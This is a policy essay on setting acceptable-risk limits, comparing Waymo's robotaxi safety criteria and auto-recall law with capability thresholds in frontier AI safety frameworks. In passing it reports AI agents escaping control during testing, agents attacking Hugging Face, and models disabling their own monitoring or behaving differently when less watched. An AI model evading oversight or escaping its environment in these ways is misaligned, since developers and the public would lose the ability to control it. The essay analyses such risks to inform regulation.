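Some of these criteria measure driving, and others measure whether engineers finished their work. The reference driver for collision avoidance can be a model of a person who is never impaired and always watches the road, a higher standard than the average driver. Under risk management, Waymo tracks every risk above "very low" until it is resolved. It also ties risk levels to collision rates, so its risk labels have a more definite meaning than those in most AI companies' reports.

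The owner of each method writes a report on the release, a steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves or rejects the release. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes them harder to change once the results are in. It sets the maximum mileage, divides that mileage among cities and plans a gradual rollout.

No formula combines the twelve results, so the final judgment is qualitative. Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can yet add up all the risks of such a system in a single number. They publish no numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators need to agree on the measures first. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to establish that a car is ready. An outsider can therefore see what Waymo checks but not how good a result has to be. Everyone who signs off on the decision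 works for the company.

### Safer than a human driver

A common answer to "how safe is safe enough?" is that a driverless car should be at least as safe as one with a human driver. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) says a car that is safer than a human-driven one has a "positive risk balance," a term it traces to a German ethics commission. In 2017 the commission concluded that automated driving was justifiable only if it promised less harm than human driving.

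Comparing a robotaxi with human drivers accounts for the danger it replaces. If a robotaxi makes a trip that a worse human driver would otherwise have made, keeping it off the road also puts people at risk. But the result depends on which drivers it is compared with. Drunk drivers are involved in about 30 percent of American traffic deaths, so a robotaxi that caused 20 percent fewer deaths than the average driver could still be more dangerous than a sober driver.

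Average risk can also fall while the risk to some road users rises. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 20 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but pedestrian deaths would double. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* lists this transfer of risk, along with fairness and negligence, among the reasons a net improvement is not enough. A person who runs a red light and kills someone can't offer years of careful driving as a defense, and a company probably shouldn't be able to either.

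A regulator could answer the objection about pedestrians by requiring that no group be worse off, much as HSE's equity criterion protects individuals. Waymo's separate review of vulnerable road users partly addresses this, but no criterion formally takes priority over the others. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the UN regulation on automated lane keeping and the EU regulation on automated driving both use human driving as the baseline, and that it remains unclear how to address anything beyond net accident statistics.

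The EU regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is one death in 250 million miles. American drivers average about three deaths over that distance. A new fleet would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death just to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is safer than those drivers. Companies cannot do that before launch, so they have to predict deaths from simulations, test drives and smaller crashes, and then check the prediction on the road.

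### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

The evidence since launch is favorable. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports Waymo's own figures for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse.

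An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also supports this. It examined roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

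The average hides large differences between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and only 35 percent in San Francisco, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, warns that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so miles driven by older versions may not predict how the current one performs. The effect on deaths is the hardest to judge, because average American drivers would have had only about three over 270 million miles.

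On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had entered a construction closure on Route 101 six days earlier, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. But similar incidents had led to a restriction in May, and the cars kept entering construction zones after the company's corrections. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and will keep the ban until Waymo shows its cars can handle such situations.

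A test of positive risk balance would not have produced this ban, because Waymo passes that test easily. The regulator acted on repeated failure at one identifiable task and limited the ban to the roads where that failure mattered most. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets. It was also easier to show that the hazard was "imminent" than it would be under the AI bills that use the word, because Waymo's cars were never more than a few days from the next construction zone.

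### Recalls and the General Motors cases

American law applies a similar test to individual defects. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 defines motor vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk of accidents," and a manufacturer has to act on a defect only if it relates to safety in that sense. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, interpreted this definition in three cases against General Motors (GM).

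The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as *Wheels*, concerned pickup truck wheels that collapsed. GM blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks, often with campers, though it had itself said that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion." The court held that a part is defective if it has a "significant number of failures" in normal operation, which includes abuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

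A significant number of failures need only be more than trivial. What counts as significant depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rate of comparable parts, and the part's importance to safety. The government had statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures among 810,000 wheels, or about one in 1,900, which the court considered clearly significant. The court still sent the case back for trial, because GM was entitled to argue that the abuse of the wheels had been too extreme to foresee.

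The judges also found that Congress used the word "unreasonable" to signal a "commonsense" balancing of safety benefits and economic cost. Manufacturers don't have to make tires that never wear out, or wheels that survive four times their specified load.

Courts struck this balance strongly in favor of safety in the next two cases. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977) concerned the pitman arm, a steering part, in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. GM's expert predicted that failures would cause two more injuries, with a less than 1 percent chance of even one death, among the roughly 40,000 cars still on the road. The majority still found an unreasonable risk, relying on three undisputed facts: GM had sold six times as many replacement pitman arms as for neighboring model years, pitman arms had broken while people were driving, and drivers could not steer when one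 broke.

In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (D.C. Circuit, 1977), badly assembled carburetors had led to at least 665 reported engine fires. GM predicted no more than three future injuries. The court replied that even an "exceedingly small" number would be "unreasonably large" from a carburetor so clearly dangerous. It added that the regulator had held off about seven years earlier, largely because GM had predicted that failures would decline, and that GM's predictions had proved wholly inaccurate.

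The judges could be strict because the remedy was cheap. The law that applied to these cars only required GM to notify owners. In 1974, Congress added the duty to repair defects for free. The carburetors had also failed to meet GM's own assembly standards, so the judges were not asking GM to build a perfect car.

An enforcement bulletin from the federal auto safety regulator, NHTSA (2016), applied these cases to self-driving software. If engineers know what causes a software hazard, a defect exists even if nothing has gone wrong on the road yet. Some defects, including those that cause a fire or a loss of control, may count as safety-related "regardless of how many injuries or accidents are likely to occur." Courts have not always gone so far. *United States v. General Motors Corp* (D.D.C. 1987), a trial court decision, treats a loss of control as only presumptively unreasonable, so the manufacturer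 can try to prove otherwise.

A software recall can be quick. When Waymo recalled about 1,200 robotaxis in May 2025 over collisions with gates and chains, it had already updated the whole fleet. But a software fix doesn't always work, as the repeated incidents in construction zones showed.

### UN and US rules in 2026

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, monitor cars after release, and document a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. S&P Global says the testing is meant to show that systems "do not pose unacceptable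 risks," so much still depends on how approval authorities interpret that phrase.

The rules are not yet fully in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026) opened a six-month period for objections to the draft regulation on approving vehicles, so the regulation can't count as adopted before late January 2027. The United States does not belong to the agreement behind that regulation and would have to write the parallel global rules into its own law.

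US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves a driverless car before it goes on the road. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration is developing requirements for how such cars behave in traffic. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the administration has also proposed no longer requiring brake pedals in highly automated cars. For now, states largely decide where robotaxis may drive. For example, a Waymo filing with California's utilities commission includes a map of the operating area that the state's motor vehicle department approved on November 21, 2025.

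### From robotaxis to frontier models

The test works for automated cars because people can compare them with human drivers, count their frequent small harms, limit where they operate, expand their use gradually and recall them. Frontier models have some of these advantages, but which ones depends on whether the model might help someone make a weapon, might act outside its developer's control, or has public weights.

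A robotaxi replaces a human driver, whose crash rate is known and whom society already tolerates. A model that explains how to make a pathogen replaces no comparable danger. Human virologists could give the same help, but no society has agreed on an acceptable rate of them helping terrorists. Using another baseline, such as the tools attackers already have, raises separate problems. For a model that acts outside its developer's control, the closest human equivalent is an employee who abuses access to a company's systems. Companies have some records of such abuse, so a regulator could compare how often people and AI agents misuse credentials on similar work. But the comparison would miss the worst cases, because a model could make thousands of copies of itself and an employee can't.

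An even bigger difference is that harm from driving can be counted. The United States has roughly 150 police-reported crashes for every traffic death, so a fall in crashes is decent evidence about deaths. Nobody knows how many failed attempts to misuse a model precede a successful biological attack. Waiting to count the attacks themselves would take too long, because a regulator would need about 15,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that a model's yearly chance of causing one is below HSE's 1 in 5,000.

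Loss of control leaves more evidence. OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and a regulator can count such incidents even if most did no harm. California banned Waymo from freeways over a handful of incidents without injuries, and it could have done so without estimating how many deaths would follow. An AI regulator could treat repeated escapes the same way. A developer that hosts its own model can look for such incidents in its logs, but once the weights are public, other people run the model on their own machines, where the developer sees almost nothing.

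Limits on where a system operates also protect less against dangerous AI capabilities than they do in driving. Confining a robotaxi to Phoenix protects people in Boston, but a pathogen made in one city can spread to every other. A developer can restrict a hosted model to vetted customers, or keep it away from the internet and certain tools, to reduce how many people and systems it can reach. But for a model that might escape, the boundary may itself fail, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. Public weights are restricted only by license terms, which a terrorist will ignore.

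Gradual expansion helps Waymo find mistakes before they cause much harm. If engineers predict one injury crash per million miles and the true rate is ten, a cap of one million miles would reveal the error after about ten injury crashes. The same approach could catch an AI agent that breaks out of its permitted environment once in 100,000 tasks, since a trial of a million tasks would show about ten cases, provided the agent behaves the same way when fewer people are watching.

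Gradual expansion does much less against rare, deliberate misuse. Suppose one person among 100 million users would attempt a biological attack. A trial with a random 1 percent of users has a 99 percent chance of leaving that person out, so a clean result would provide very little evidence about the safety of a full release. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can expand access gradually only before publication, by first offering the model through its own servers.

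The defect cases suggest a way to avoid some of these gaps. The court in the steering case didn't need a reliable forecast of deaths, because it treated the failure itself as unacceptable. An AI law could likewise list failures that count as unreasonable risks without a forecast, such as a model disabling its own monitoring, or a known method that reliably gets weapon instructions from a model despite its safeguards. *Wheels* supports including foreseeable misuse, and a developer that tests whether its model helps with weapons can hardly call such requests unforeseeable. But those cases only required manufacturers to send owners a letter, and a judge asked to order the withdrawal of a model worth billions might strike the commonsense balance differently.

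Hosted and public models differ most in how easily they can be recalled. A developer can withdraw or patch a hosted model for every user within hours, which is better than carmakers have usually managed. According to a Senate report cited in *Wheels*, the predecessor to the carburetor litigation, 75 percent of owners responded to recalls when the manufacturer paid for repairs, but only 7.6 percent did in one case where GM refused to pay. Even a complete withdrawal can't remove instructions that a user has saved or a copy of the model that has escaped.

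Once a model's weights are public, the developer can do little more about a defect than tell the people who have copies, as the 1966 act originally required GM to do for car owners. A warning about faulty steering gives a driver good reason to bring the car in, but someone who wants a model's help with a weapon has good reason to keep the old copy, so the developer has to make the right decision about publishing the first time.

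## From risk limits to capability thresholds

AI companies usually decide whether to release a model by testing what it can do, rather than by estimating the yearly chance of a catastrophe. They compare the results with a capability threshold, the level at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 company policies and lists capability thresholds first among their shared features.

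Capability thresholds are attractive because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. A company can give a model a few hundred virology problems and count the right answers. To estimate the risk, it would also have to know how many people want to use a pathogen as a weapon, how competent they are, and how well hospitals would cope. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on would-be attackers.

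A threshold defined by what a model can do doesn't specify how much risk it allows. Suppose a company's threshold for biology allows a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster, and its threshold for hacking allows 1 in 100,000. The company could be spending heavily on the smaller risk without knowing it. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was.

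### Working back from a limit

Their proposal is to derive the capability threshold from a risk limit:

1. Set a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm.
2. Model the routes by which an AI system could cause that harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would cross the limit.
4. Attach safeguards that would bring a model at that level back under it.

American nuclear regulators use their safety goals in a similar way, to judge whether reactors in general need a new requirement.

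An illustrative calculation shows what the steps involve. Take HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year as the most that a model may add to the chance of a mass-casualty attack, and assume that one capable group makes an attempt every two years. The most that the model may add to an attempt's chance of success is

m = L / n

where L is the yearly limit and n is the number of attempts a year. That gives 0.0002 / 0.5 = 0.0004, or 0.04 percentage points. A group with a 1 percent chance of success without the model could have at most a 1.04 percent chance with it.

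To show that a model stays below this figure, researchers would have to observe people trying to make a weapon with its help. The easiest case to test is one in which nobody could succeed without the model, so every success can be attributed to it. If n trials produce no successes, the true success rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.04 percent therefore takes about 7,500 trials with no successes. Each trial would have to be a complete attempt, or a harmless simulation of one that takes weeks of laboratory work, and no study with human volunteers could run nearly that many.

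| Attempts | Most the model may add to each attempt's chance of success | Trials needed, all without success |
|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | 0.2 percentage points | 1,500 |
| One every two years | 0.04 percentage points | 7,500 |
| One a year | 0.02 percentage points | 15,000 |
| Ten a year | 0.002 percentage points | 150,000 |

A realistic study is much smaller. If 30 volunteers all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent. With one attempt every two years, the risk could be almost 5 percent a year, nearly 240 times the limit.

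The required sample is larger if some groups would succeed without the model. Researchers would then need a second set of volunteers, working without the model, to measure the difference in success rates. If 1 percent succeeded unaided, each set would need about 335,000 people to show that the model adds less than 0.04 percentage points to the success rate, even if both sets did equally well.

The number of attempts is also a guess, and the model may change it in a way that no test of its abilities would detect. Suppose a model makes nobody more competent but leads more people to try, so that attempts rise from 0.5 to 0.6 a year. If each has a 1 percent chance of success, the yearly risk rises by 0.1 percentage points, five times the limit.

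An AI regulator may have to divide the limit among several dangers. Koessler and colleagues recount that American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic gas and blast, until the US regulator merged them into one limit of about the same total. If an AI regulator split 1 in 5,000 equally between biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, the biological share would allow a model to add only 0.013 points, and the trials needed would rise to 22,500.

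The choice of country matters even more. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. It found a British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of 1 in a billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels. With the Swiss limit, the same calculation gives a requirement of 1.5 billion trials.

### A proxy and a margin of safety

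Since nobody can measure the final outcome, the threshold has to use something easier to test. One way is to divide the route to harm into stages. Koessler and colleagues mention an OpenAI study that used five stages for biological weapons: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They suggest giving each stage to different assessors, partly because someone who sees only one stage can less easily steer the overall estimate toward a convenient number.

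To continue the illustration, suppose the model helps only with planning, and a group with a good plan has only a 1 in 100 chance of completing the remaining steps. The model may then raise the chance of producing a good plan by up to 4 percentage points, because 4 percent of 1 percent is 0.04 percent. If nobody can produce such a plan unaided, a study in which 75 volunteers use the model and all fail is enough to show that the model is under the threshold. If a fifth of people can, the study needs about 540 volunteers in each of two groups, which is expensive but possible.

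The drawback is that the result now depends on the 1 in 100 estimate. If the true figure is 1 in 10, the model can be allowed to add only 0.4 percentage points to the chance of success at the planning stage, and the study would need 750 people instead of 75. Testing stages separately also understates the danger of a model that helps at every stage. If a model doubled a group's chance of success at each of the five stages from 20 to 40 percent, the group's chance of completing all five would rise from 0.03 percent to 1 percent, which is about 25 times the permitted increase.

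Companies mostly use even less direct proxies, such as scores on sets of questions, so the threshold needs a margin of safety. Koessler and colleagues think the margin should be larger the more severe and irreversible the harm. A regulator that feared a tenfold error in the 1 in 100 figure could require safeguards once a model added 0.4 points to the planning stage instead of 4. A company can also leave a margin for progress between assessments. If its scientists think danger begins at a score of 70 on some test, and scores rise by up to 10 points between full assessments, it should act at 60. With either margin, the company will sometimes restrict a model that was harmless.

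The last step is to work out how effective the safeguards must be. If an unprotected model would add 2 percentage points to an attempt's chance of success, safeguards have to remove 98 percent of that increase to bring it down to 0.04 points. If a later model would add 20 points, they have to remove 99.8 percent. Under a policy with one threshold and one fixed set of safeguards, the risk will therefore climb again as models move further past the threshold.

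### Whether the derivation is worth doing

A limit on risk has some advantages over a limit on capability. It refers directly to the harm that people outside the company would suffer, and it leaves companies free to choose their own safeguards, as supporters of SB 1047 wanted. Koessler and colleagues add that one limit can cover both biology and hacking, so that a company spends its safety budget consistently, though they concede that estimating the risks would achieve this without any limit.

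Their main argument against risk limits is that the risk estimates are poor. Another is that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has more consequences than anyone can foresee or fairly blame on its maker. They would address this by defining which consequences count. A rule might include harm from criminals who use the model but not harm to workers it displaces. They also worry that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, so a regulator may have to make its own. Someone also has to decide what a life is worth and how cautious to be, but companies already make those choices implicitly whenever they release a model.

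They conclude that companies should set a risk limit, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the thresholds. The illustration suggests that this moves unreliable estimates into assumptions, such as one attempt every two years or a 1 in 100 chance of surviving the later stages, rather than eliminating them. This is still an improvement, provided the company publishes the assumptions, because critics can dispute each one before a particular model is at stake, and a company that changes one after seeing a bad result will have to explain why.

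The second step is the most likely to go wrong, because a limit can't protect against a route to harm that nobody thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### What the companies have adopted

The 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which has applied to Google DeepMind's models since April, sets two kinds of threshold that trigger safeguards. "Critical capability levels" mark abilities that could lead to severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation or automated AI research. "Tracked capability levels," which are new in this version, cover lesser but still significant risks. Google sets the critical levels by analyzing the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and identifying the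 minimum abilities a model would need to cause it. This is close to the second and third steps of the derivation, but it doesn't start from a risk limit. Google also sets alert thresholds to catch a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, had two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needed safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needed them during development as well. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess these four risks.

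Anthropic began with the strictest rule and has moved furthest from it. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels." Version 3.0 changed this commitment in early 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own plans, which consist of a roadmap of safety work and regular Risk Reports on its models. Reaching a capability threshold therefore no longer automatically restricts the company. An amendment in April gave more power over outside review to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. According to Anthropic, the trust can request an external review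 of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

Opinions differ on whether this was a retreat. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but adds that the net effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies react. Both can be right. An unconditional promise does little good if a company will abandon it under pressure, but outsiders could at least tell when Anthropic had broken the old one, which will be much harder with a policy that requires a good argument.

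None of the three companies gives a number for acceptable residual risk. Google requires residual risk to be at "an acceptable level" and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis. OpenAI's 2025 test was whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defined severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under the laws in California, New York and Illinois but fall well below OpenAI's definition.

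The companies give themselves some room to weigh benefits. Google may accept weaker protection for a model's weights if it decides that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation." OpenAI defined its 2025 test in terms of risk alone. Anthropic's more flexible policy allows it to consider benefits when it makes its case for a model.

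Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all take account of competitors. Google considers the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models when it judges whether its own residual risk is acceptable, reasoning that its release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and poorly protected. It may also treat its security as adequate because it matches what others apply to similar models. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, as long as it publicly acknowledged the change and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's policy has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors.

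The thresholds also matter less for models used inside the companies than for models released outside them. Google requires deployment safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model externally. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published four months after the attack, describes protections for each stage of a model's life, starting with sandboxes during research and close monitoring when OpenAI's staff use a model.

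### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice is stricter about procedure. Developers who sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must explain why their capability tiers keep the risk acceptable, and they must add a safety margin to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that users get around. This is the closest any official text has come to deriving capability thresholds from a risk limit, although the developer still chooses the limit.

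The Code doesn't list a model's benefits among the acceptance criteria, and it is more cautious than Google about comparisons with other models. A developer may do less testing on a model that is no riskier than an existing one. But it can't use the existing model as the reference if there are reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable, so a competitor's weak safeguards don't lower the standard.

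A developer can still write a safety framework in the expected form without reducing risk much. METR (2025) published a fill-in template for such a framework, based mainly on the Code, but warned that it did not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

The companies' allowance for rivals rests on the idea of marginal risk. The idea is appealing because it seems unfair to hold a developer responsible for harm that would have happened without it, and because withholding a model that adds no danger deprives its users of a useful tool and protects nobody. Koessler and colleagues prefer to measure marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, but they insist on absolute numbers, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks.

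Limits on the risk a model adds require a baseline, which is difficult to choose. It could be a world without AI, the models on sale today, or only those sold by other companies. If developers may also count the models they expect rivals to release, each could act recklessly partly because it expects the others to do so.

If each new model is compared with the best model already available, small increases in risk can also add up. In the earlier illustration, there is one attempt every two years, with a 1 percent chance of success without AI, and each new model is allowed to add up to 0.04 percentage points to that chance. If each adds 0.03 points, an attempt has a 1.6 percent chance of success after 20 releases, and the yearly risk of a successful attack has risen from 0.5 to 0.8 percent. The chance of success has increased by 15 times the limit for a single model, yet no developer has broken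 the rule. With several companies each releasing a few models a year, this could take less than two years.

Companies can abandon safeguards in the same way. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models with equally good filters, and one removes its filter. The other can argue that attackers will use the unfiltered model, so its own filter protects nobody. Once both filters are gone, neither company reduces the risk by restoring its filter alone. Google accepts part of this argument when it writes that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection.

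A similar puzzle arises in negligence law when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Each person who started a fire could say that the house would have burned anyway. Courts have generally held both responsible, because otherwise the owner could recover from neither.

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. OpenAI's 2025 framework did this for biological and chemical weapons by measuring a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Under a fixed baseline, the second release in the illustration would already fail, because the total increase would be 0.06 points. But a fixed baseline becomes outdated. If anyone can download a model that gives the same help, blocking the next one does little good and restricts researchers more than terrorists.

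A regulator could keep both figures, using the total increase since a fixed date to judge when the rules for the whole industry need tightening, and the marginal figure to judge whether withdrawing a particular model would make people safer. It should also distinguish between downloaded and hosted rivals. Downloaded models belong in the baseline because they can't be recalled. A hosted model stays available only as long as the regulator allows it, so if its filter is weak, the better response is to order the company to fix it. HSE's treatment of railways and car travel follows the same reasoning.

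### A common scale of hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, would take the choice of thresholds away from the companies. It says AI has no "common measuring stick." The federal standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

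Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and check that safeguards matched the level. Under the July FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would instead retain its own licensed verifier and face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to a summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026). These verifiers would have more reason than federal examiners to fear losing a client.

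A common scale would solve some of the problems with company thresholds. "High" would mean the same thing at every developer, and a company could not loosen its own definition after a disappointing test. The agencies would also avoid the moving baseline if they defined levels only by what a model can do, because a rival's careless release would then not lower a model's level.

The two scales that the proposal draws on are easier to apply than an AI scale would be. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the harm could spread if safeguards failed. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention bases its biosafety levels on what scientists know about each pathogen, such as how it spreads and whether a treatment exists. An inspector can measure a plutonium inventory, but evaluators have to infer a model's abilities from tests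 that can miss some of them. Those abilities can also grow after release when users connect the model to new tools, so it might need a higher level a few months later.

The proposal also sets no risk limit, so the agencies would first have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which the companies have avoided doing. If they set the levels by judgment alone, the safeguards for a given level might allow a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of catastrophe or a 1 in 100 chance, and nobody would know which. The proposal doesn't describe a level at which a company may not release a model at all. Biosafety levels don't have one either, since the highest, level 4, sets the conditions under which a laboratory may work with Ebola. That makes sense for a virus in a sealed room, but a model has to be released to be of any use to the public, and there may be no adequate safeguards for a sufficiently dangerous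 one.

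## How well AI risk can be estimated

Most of the tests described so far require an estimate of the probability of harm. For misuse of a frontier model, that probability depends on how many people try to cause harm, how much the model helps them and how often safeguards stop them. A cost-benefit test also requires an estimate of the damage a successful attempt would cause. If a model might cause harm on its own, its behavior matters more than the number of attackers. The evidence on these inputs ranges from decades of records to almost nothing.

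Regulators ask for estimates of AI risk. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, tells developers to use "state of the art" methods of risk modeling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no agreement on which methods those are.

### Expert forecasts of an epidemic

One way to estimate a probability is to ask experts. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) released *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which it called the largest study of expert views on AI and biological weapons. The panel had 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments.

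Each of them estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again for 13 scenarios about what AI could do, and for some of those with safeguards added. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, gives the experts' medians:

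| Assumption | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include measures against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA check their customers and orders.

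If these medians are roughly right, AI could exceed HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000. The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent is 60 times the limit, and even with safeguards, the rise from 0.3 to 0.4 percent is five times the limit. An AI developer couldn't take credit for the whole reduction from safeguards, because part of it depends on a law about DNA suppliers.

A later FRI survey of 77 people shows more clearly the disagreement that a median hides. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked a slightly broader question that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. Their definition covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median was again 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

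At $10 million per death, a safeguard that halves the risk of losing 100,000 people is worth $25 million a year if the annual risk is 0.005%, the low estimate, and $5 billion a year if it is 1%, the high estimate. An annual cost of $500 million would be far more than the benefit at the low estimate and far less at the high one. A disproportion factor of 10 wouldn't resolve the disagreement, since it raises the low figure only to $250 million.

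The assumed size of the disaster matters as much as its probability. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a six-input model to estimate that AI could raise the yearly risk of an attack from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per attack. FRI's estimated rise of 1.2 percentage points, at its minimum of 100,000 deaths, gives only 1,200 expected deaths a year. The probabilities in the two studies are fairly close, but this is weak confirmation because FRI also helped with a forecasting survey for the six-input model.

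### Checking the forecasters

Most of FRI's experts expected AI to reach the abilities in their scenarios between 2030 and 2040. But FRI and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top virologists in April 2025, before the study came out.

The experts' own estimates implied that the risk for 2028 should then have been close to 1.5 percent. But the median in FRI's later survey, conducted after o3's result, was still 0.3 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the panels were different, but it suggests that people estimate a higher risk when they imagine AI passing a test than they do after it has passed.

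Most forecasts of AI progress have underestimated its speed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

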